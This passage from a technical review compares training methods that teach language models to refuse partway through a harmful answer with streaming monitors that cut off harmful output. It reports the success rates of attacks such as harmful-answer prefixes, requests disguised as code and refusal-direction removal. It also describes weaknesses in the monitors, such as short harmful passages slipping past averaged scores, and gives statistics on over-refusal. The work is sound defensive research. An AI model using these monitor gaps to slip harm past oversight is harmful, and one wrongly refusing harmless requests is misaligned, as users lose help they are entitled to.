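| Random removal without recovery examples | 83.7% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal, which combines the two | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

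Random removal protected the model against attacks that weaken refusal from inside and against requests disguised as code, but not after a harmful opening. The removal applied to tokens throughout the training text, yet the model learned to recover from harmful text only after it had seen examples of recovery. A refusal signal that is hard to suppress is evidently not enough to make a model correct itself.

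The combination worked less consistently on other models. In Mistral-7B, the code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. In Llama-2-7B, the attack that removes a refusal direction computed from the newly trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The results are weak evidence about recovery deep in a response, because the main comparison gives one figure for harmful openings without separating them by length, and the openings in training were all short.

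### Making one early decision explicit

Ma and colleagues accept that the early tokens have the most influence and try to use this. Their method, ShallowDefend, puts an assessment and a decision label before each reply. It targets attacks spread over several turns, in which each message looks harmless.

Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn. In one version, a simple rule checks whether the label is "refuse" in conversations built from harmful requests and "comply" in harmless ones. In the other, a separate classifier judges the reply, and the model can also redirect the user safely.

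With the simple rule, the average share of safe responses on five sets of attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Without training, asking for an assessment and a label raised it to only 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively. Attacks written by people remained difficult. The trained Llama responded safely to 58.5% of them with the rule and 71.1% with the classifier.

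The decision line matters more for safety than the assessment. When the researchers trained Llama without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, and on human-written attacks the model was less safe than the original. Training without the assessment lowered safety much less, but the model refused more harmless requests.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the decision protects the rest of the reply. They forced the label to be "refuse", supplied the start of a harmful reply and let the model continue. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama resisted short openings well, but its resistance weakened as the openings got longer. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one, and about the same with longer openings.

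An explicit decision can therefore make the first refusal more reliable without teaching the model to correct itself later. This is a reasonable choice if users can write only their own messages, the situation Ma and colleagues had in mind. It is much less suitable for an open model, where anyone can write part of the response.

### What does recovery training cost?

The clearest drawback is over-refusal. The table compares each method with its own starting point, and lower figures are better. The first three rows use XSTest, and the last uses a mixture of XSTest and another set of borderline questions.

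| Method and model | Compared with | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa, Llama-3-70B | Ordinary safety training | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| ShallowDefend with the simple rule, Llama-3.1-8B | Standard chat model | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend with the simple rule, Qwen3-8B | Standard chat model | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B | Further training on ordinary refusals | 39.5% | 29.0% |

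Yuan and colleagues reduced DeRTa's figure to 18.0% by adding 200 borderline questions to the training data, while the average success rate of attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good tradeoff, but the added questions came from XSTest and the researchers tested on the rest of that set, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of borderline question.

DeepRefusal looks better partly because its baseline is so poor. Its training data also included 500 borderline examples from the start. Across settings of the method, wrong refusals rose with the probability of removing the direction, from 20.0% when the researchers never removed it to 49.5% when they always did.

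Letting a model correct itself at any token also raises the risk of mistaken refusals, which short test questions can miss. If a model had a 0.1% chance of mistakenly refusing at each token, it would break off a harmless 500-token answer about 39% of the time. A model that could refuse only at the first token would do so 0.1% of the time. The risk grows with the length of the answer, so a model that is equally likely to refuse at any token needs a far lower rate of mistaken refusals per token.

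Training the model to refuse anywhere can also leave broken sentences. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery examples are not coherent text. DeRTa goes further and trains "sorry" after every word, even where an apology could not naturally follow. Half a sentence of harmful detail followed by an apology is still better than the whole answer. Stopping mid-sentence does more harm when the refusal is mistaken, or when the missing part would have made the answer safer. Young similarly says that stopping partway may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and giving context.

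Losses of general ability were mostly small, but they depended on the test. Qi and colleagues' model won 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. DeRTa barely changed Llama-3-70B's average helpfulness score when training began from the base model. When training began from the finished chat version, the average fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

In Xie and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal reduced conversation quality more than knowledge. The MMLU score was almost unchanged at 63.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Further training on ordinary refusals had already lowered it to 6.27, so recovery training accounts for only part of the loss. ShallowDefend lowered Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.20 to 5.86 with the simple rule but raised Qwen's from 6.08 to 7.36. Its average on general ability tests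 hardly changed, but those tests left out the chat format and the instruction to assess and decide, so they could not detect most effects of the new behaviour on ordinary chats.

Training a model to backtrack may reduce the quality of its answers more. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that an instruction-tuned model whose training data followed the recipe from *Backtracking for Safety* gave significantly worse answers than a standard one, as judged by Gemini 2.0. Lyu and colleagues trained on harmless instructions to preserve ordinary behaviour, but they report no measure of wrong refusals or general ability, so the effect of training at varied positions on either is unknown.

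### Do the trained models stop inside sentences?

DeRTa and recovery examples both train models to refuse in mid-sentence, but the trained models may not actually do so. Qi, Lyu, Yuan, Xie, Ma and their colleagues did not measure correction within sentences separately from correction at the ends of sentences.

Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if a refusal phrase appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, so a model would usually pass whether it stopped at the next word or finished its harmful sentence before refusing. Qi and colleagues judged whole outputs, so their results don't show when a model corrected itself. Yuan and colleagues came closest to measuring this because they recorded the token at which each refusal appeared. But a token's position doesn't show whether the model stopped mid-sentence, since token 30 may be the end of a sentence in one response and the middle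 of a phrase in another.

The stricter count by Yuan and colleagues gives only indirect evidence that a model can correct itself at any token. Few responses contained any harmful step before the refusal, but the model could have refused either in mid-sentence or at the end of a harmless first sentence.

Researchers could test this by measuring how much DeRTa training raises the probability of "sorry" just after a full stop and inside a phrase, in harmful answers that the model had not seen. If the probability rises mainly after full stops, the model has learned to recover more often, but still mainly when a sentence ends. DeRTa's loss trains the model to say "sorry" equally at both kinds of position, so a difference that remained after training would be strong evidence that sentence ends have a lasting influence on refusal.

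## Should a separate monitor check every token, every sentence or the whole response?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model stopping itself can add a second system that reads the response and cuts it off if it is harmful. The developer then chooses when that system checks the response.

A streaming monitor scores the response while the model is writing it. Unlike a refusal, the monitor adds no text, so it can stop the response in the middle of a phrase. An ordinary filter checks only the finished response, so the software must either hide the response until the check is done or show text that it may have to withdraw.

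The drawback is that the monitor can't see the tokens that come next, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that the same opening words may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

Some monitors are separate language models, while others are probes on the protected model's own activations, like the one Zhang and colleagues applied to an inserted assistant header. *PGuard* (2026) uses the same computation to predict the next token and to score the text so far, so the response doesn't have to be processed a second time.

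### How false alarms add up

False alarms build up over many checks, just as mistaken refusals do in a model trained to refuse at any token. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the checks are independent, the share of harmless responses that n checks will stop is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

In an invented example, f is 0.01%, each response has 1,000 tokens and each sentence has 20. The example also assumes that harm can begin at any token and that the monitor always detects it at the next check.

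| When the monitor checks | Number of checks | Harmless responses stopped | Average harmful tokens written before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 |
| Every sentence end | 50 | 0.5% | About 10 |
| Every 32 tokens | 31 | 0.3% | About 16 |
| End of the response | 1 | 0.01% | About 500 |

The comparison puts the token-level monitor at a disadvantage because it uses the same false-alarm rate for every check. A developer could raise the score needed for a stop until the token-level monitor also stopped only 0.5% of harmless responses. This would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0005% per token. The monitor might then need stronger evidence of harm before stopping a response, and it would lose some of its speed advantage.

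### Neighbouring scores are not independent

In practice, the scores at tokens 500 and 501 depend on almost the same text, so a monitor that wrongly flags one will often flag the other. If errors always came in blocks of 20 tokens, 1,000 checks would wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless responses, about the same as 50 independent checks. If the monitor made the same error at every token of a response, the rate would be 0.01%.

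In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a detector based on Qwen2.5-7B on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it checked them only once complete, and 36.8% when it checked after every token. False alarms accumulated over the repeated checks, but they were correlated. If they had been independent at the original rate, the detector would have stopped most harmless responses of 200 tokens, even if a stop required ten flags. Part of the increase came from using the detector on unfinished text, which it had not seen in training.

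Averaging several scores can remove isolated errors, but correlation limits the benefit. If each score has a standard deviation σ and any two have a correlation ρ, the average of M scores has a standard deviation of

σ × √( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ).

If 16 scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of 0.25σ. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.73σ, so averaging removes only about a quarter of the noise.

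Averaging also delays the stop. Suppose each harmless token scores 0 and each harmful token scores 1, and the monitor stops a response when the average of the last 16 scores reaches 0.5. It will stop after eight harmful tokens. A harmful passage of only five tokens raises the average to at most 0.31, so the monitor misses it.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a method, E-valuator, that limits false alarms over the whole response instead of at each check. After every check it computes

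M(t) = P(scores so far, if the response is bad) / P(scores so far, if it is good),

and raises an alarm when M(t) reaches 1/α. With α at 1%, the threshold is 100. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that a good response has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it, however many checks there are and however correlated the scores. The guarantee is exact only if the two probabilities are, and in practice developers have to estimate them from examples.

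### What label should a harmless opening get?

Most training data has one label for each whole response. When a response starts harmlessly and turns harmful, developers must decide what the monitor should learn from the opening.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers generated training examples from a constitution, a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and gave every token the label of the complete response. At each token, the monitor predicts whether the full response will be harmful, and the software stops the response if the prediction exceeds a threshold. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each prediction with the highest one so far, to match how the monitor is used, where a later low score can't undo a stop.

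A forecast of this kind can penalise innocent text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two responses with the same harmless opening, only one of which becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5. Their newer monitor, a probe on the protected model's activations, instead gives token t the weight

w(t) = exp( z(t)/τ ) / Σ exp( z(s)/τ ),

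where z is the averaged raw score, the sum covers all scored positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If z is −4 in the opening and 2 in the harmful part, and τ is 1, a harmful token has about 400 times the weight of an opening token. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless response, the same formula gives most weight to the highest scores, which are the ones most likely to cause a false alarm.

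In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tried to find the first harmful token in each harmful response. They cut the response after every token and had several models write continuations from each cut. A cut counted as risky if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. This test alone could mark a harmless opening as risky because of what the models wrote next, so a second model also had to judge that the text before the cut was unsafe. They labelled the first token that met both conditions, and everything after it, as harmful.

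Li and colleagues used a simpler rule to label tokens for their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. This is crude because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the dangerous detail. They also trained the monitor to predict the label of the whole response, and penalised it for labelling a response harmful without labelling any of its tokens harmful.

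For part of their data, Lenin and colleagues generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began without having to search for it. When they trained their monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, they gave extra weight to the tokens within 16 positions of this point.

| Monitor described by | Label for a harmless opening | What stops the response |
|---|---|---|
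| Sharma and colleagues | Harmful | One score above a threshold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Harmful, with very little weight | A high moving average triggers a second classifier, and their combined score decides |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Safe | Two flagged tokens in a row |
| Li and colleagues | Safe | A set number of flagged tokens in total |
| Lenin and colleagues | Safe | One score of at least 0.975, or two in a row of at least 0.70 |

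The rule in the last row can catch very short harmful answers, which long averages miss. The probe by Cunningham and colleagues uses 16-token averages in training and a moving average in operation. The moving average requires storing only one number.

The Streaming Content Monitor's rule has a different weakness. It counts flagged tokens anywhere in the response, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach the number that stops it. When Li and colleagues raised that number from one to ten, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

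### Monitors that judge the request instead of the response

A monitor can do well on standard tests without learning to detect when harm begins. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so a monitor trained on it could learn to recognise dangerous requests and ignore the responses.

To detect this shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one turned harmful partway through. After the first round of training, the monitor flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm.

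The researchers then trained a copy of the monitor on such pairs and averaged its parameters with the original's. This raised the average F1 score on six English test sets from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags. But averaging weakened detection partway through a response. In an earlier round of the work, the newly trained copy caught 72.6% of mid-response harm, while the averaged model caught 47.6% despite its better F1 score. Developers who choose a monitor by its overall score may therefore get one that is worse at detecting harm mid-response.

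The results for Qwen3Guard also depend on how researchers measure timing. In about 86% of the 813 responses the Qwen team tested, the first flag fell within the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. But *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that both Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop responses before the harm began.

The two findings are compatible because a flag can be in the right sentence and still come before the dangerous words. If many of the Qwen team's responses were harmful from the first sentence, as in the HaloGuard data, a monitor that flagged the request would also have scored well. Fang and colleagues used 300 responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate, and people marked the first explicitly harmful token.

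Their own monitor uses no token labels. It starts with a filter trained on whole responses, finds internal features that are more active on unsafe examples, and adds up their activity at each token. It stopped responses closer to the marked tokens, which suggests that a whole-response filter already contains much of the information a streaming monitor needs.

### How much harmful text gets through?

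Few published evaluations count the harmful tokens that a reader would have seen. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of their tokens, which is 180 tokens in a 1,000-token answer. It stopped over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. The 18% average doesn't measure how many of those tokens were harmful, and a monitor could improve it by stopping responses too early.

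*SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor, which checks at the end of each sentence, caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41%. Reasoning is harder to monitor. Qwen3Guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 responses that included a model's reasoning.

Neither of Anthropic's two papers reports a detection delay. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the monitor flags it at any point, although the text before the flag may already contain some of the answer. A bug in the surrounding software can add to the delay. While testers were trying to break the first system, an error let up to 128 more tokens through after the monitor had flagged a response.

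The false-alarm rates vary even more, mainly because the test data differ. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless responses on test sets with many borderline cases, and the largest Streaming Content Monitor wrongly flagged 2.3% on its own test set. Sharma and colleagues measured ordinary use, where most conversations are far from borderline. Their input and output monitors together caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused 44% of traffic.

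In a background trial in December 2025, the newer Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%. If errors were independent across tokens, a monitor checking a 1,000-token response would need a false-alarm rate of about one in two million per token to stay within that limit. A monitor can evidently check every token with few false alarms if it smooths its scores and runs a second classifier before stopping the response.

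Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% overstates the benefit of the new design. When they measured a version of the older design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

### How much does continuous checking cost?

Checking more often need not mean much more computing. A filter that starts again at each check reads the early text many times. With a check every 32 tokens, a 1,024-token response requires it to read

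32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens,

or 16.5 times the length of the response. A streaming monitor stores its earlier results and processes each new token once. When the Qwen team compared the two approaches, the streaming version's total time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while the repeated filter's grew much faster. The streaming version's F1 score was about two points lower.

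The size of the monitor then matters more than the number of checks. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. HaloGuard 2.0 has only 0.8 billion parameters and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it monitors 64 responses at once.

Probes need even less computation because they reuse activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the usual way to use this difference, in which a monitor that needs little computation clears most of the text and one that needs more checks only the doubtful cases.

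| Anthropic system | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Refusals in ordinary use | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for request and response | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One monitor that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

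Reading the request and response together helps a monitor judge answers whose meaning is clear only from the question. In the last system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger monitor. The evidence that this saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves safety. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the last system, and at the first system's rate they would have found between three and four.

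### Asking the model to check its own text

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, use the model itself as the monitor. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, pauses the response every 32 tokens and adds a question about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. It then compares the probabilities the model gives to those two words. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the question and the model continues. Otherwise, the software returns to the last point that passed the check, and the model tries again from there or gives a safe reply.

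The method needs no extra training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with no checks, with a single check and with checks throughout the response.

| Model and test | No checks | One check | Checks throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HEx-PHI harmful requests | 77.5% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HEx-PHI harmful requests | 44.4% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, requests disguised as code | 96.4% | 92.3% | 60.5% |
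| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, requests disguised as code | 93.3% | 67.6% | 30.2% |

On HEx-PHI, one early check prevented most of the harm, so the models could usually recognise it within the first few dozen tokens. When the request was disguised, later checks mattered much more, though many attacks still succeeded. A model can't use these checks to correct harm it doesn't recognise in its own text, but a separate monitor may miss different harms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either did alone.

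Phan and colleagues also compared intervals from 1 to 256 tokens and found that checking every 16 tokens best balanced safety and speed. Very frequent checks were slow, and they suggest that long gaps let the method miss important passages. To save time, they trained a small network to predict how many checks a request needs. With Llama, this cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer to 8%, and a set of harmless summaries took about 4,000 seconds. With a single fixed check for every request, 10% of the attacks succeeded and the summaries took 4,822 seconds.

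Checking throughout the response hardly changed the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Those questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test for false alarms.

### Sentence ends or fixed intervals?

A monitor might wait until the end of a sentence because a complete statement is easier to judge. *SentGuard* argues that token-level monitors make unstable decisions and raise frequent false alarms because they work from fragments of meaning. This is a fair objection to acting on a single score, but a token-level monitor normally uses all the earlier text as well, and it can wait for several high scores before stopping the response.

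Another weakness of checking at punctuation is that the timing depends on the text. A long sentence, a list without full stops or a block of code can delay the check, whether by accident or because a user asked for that format. The monitor then has the same problem as a model that refuses only after finishing its sentence. Checking every 32 tokens avoids this delay because wording and punctuation can't lengthen the gap between checks, but the monitor may still fail to recognise harmful text.

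The effect of a late check depends on whether the software shows text before the monitor has approved it. *SentGuard* releases only sentences that have passed, so a very long sentence makes the reader wait but doesn't expose unchecked text. If the software shows each token immediately, the reader could see that entire sentence before the first check.

Holding back a little text can also give the model a chance to correct itself. The Qwen team combined Qwen3Guard with software that kept a buffer of 40 tokens, went back to an earlier point when Qwen3Guard flagged the text, and allowed up to five new attempts. The share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B to a set of harmful requests rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with reasoning off, and from 43.8% to 72.0% with reasoning on. Users had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens with reasoning off and 101 with it on.

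For most chat services, the best choice is probably to score every token with a fast monitor, run a slower check when the score is high, and buffer the text briefly before displaying it. If only a slower monitor is available, it can run at the end of each sentence or after a fixed number of tokens, whichever comes first. With a limit of 32 tokens and a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the reader would wait at most about two thirds of a second for each new piece of text, plus the time for the check.
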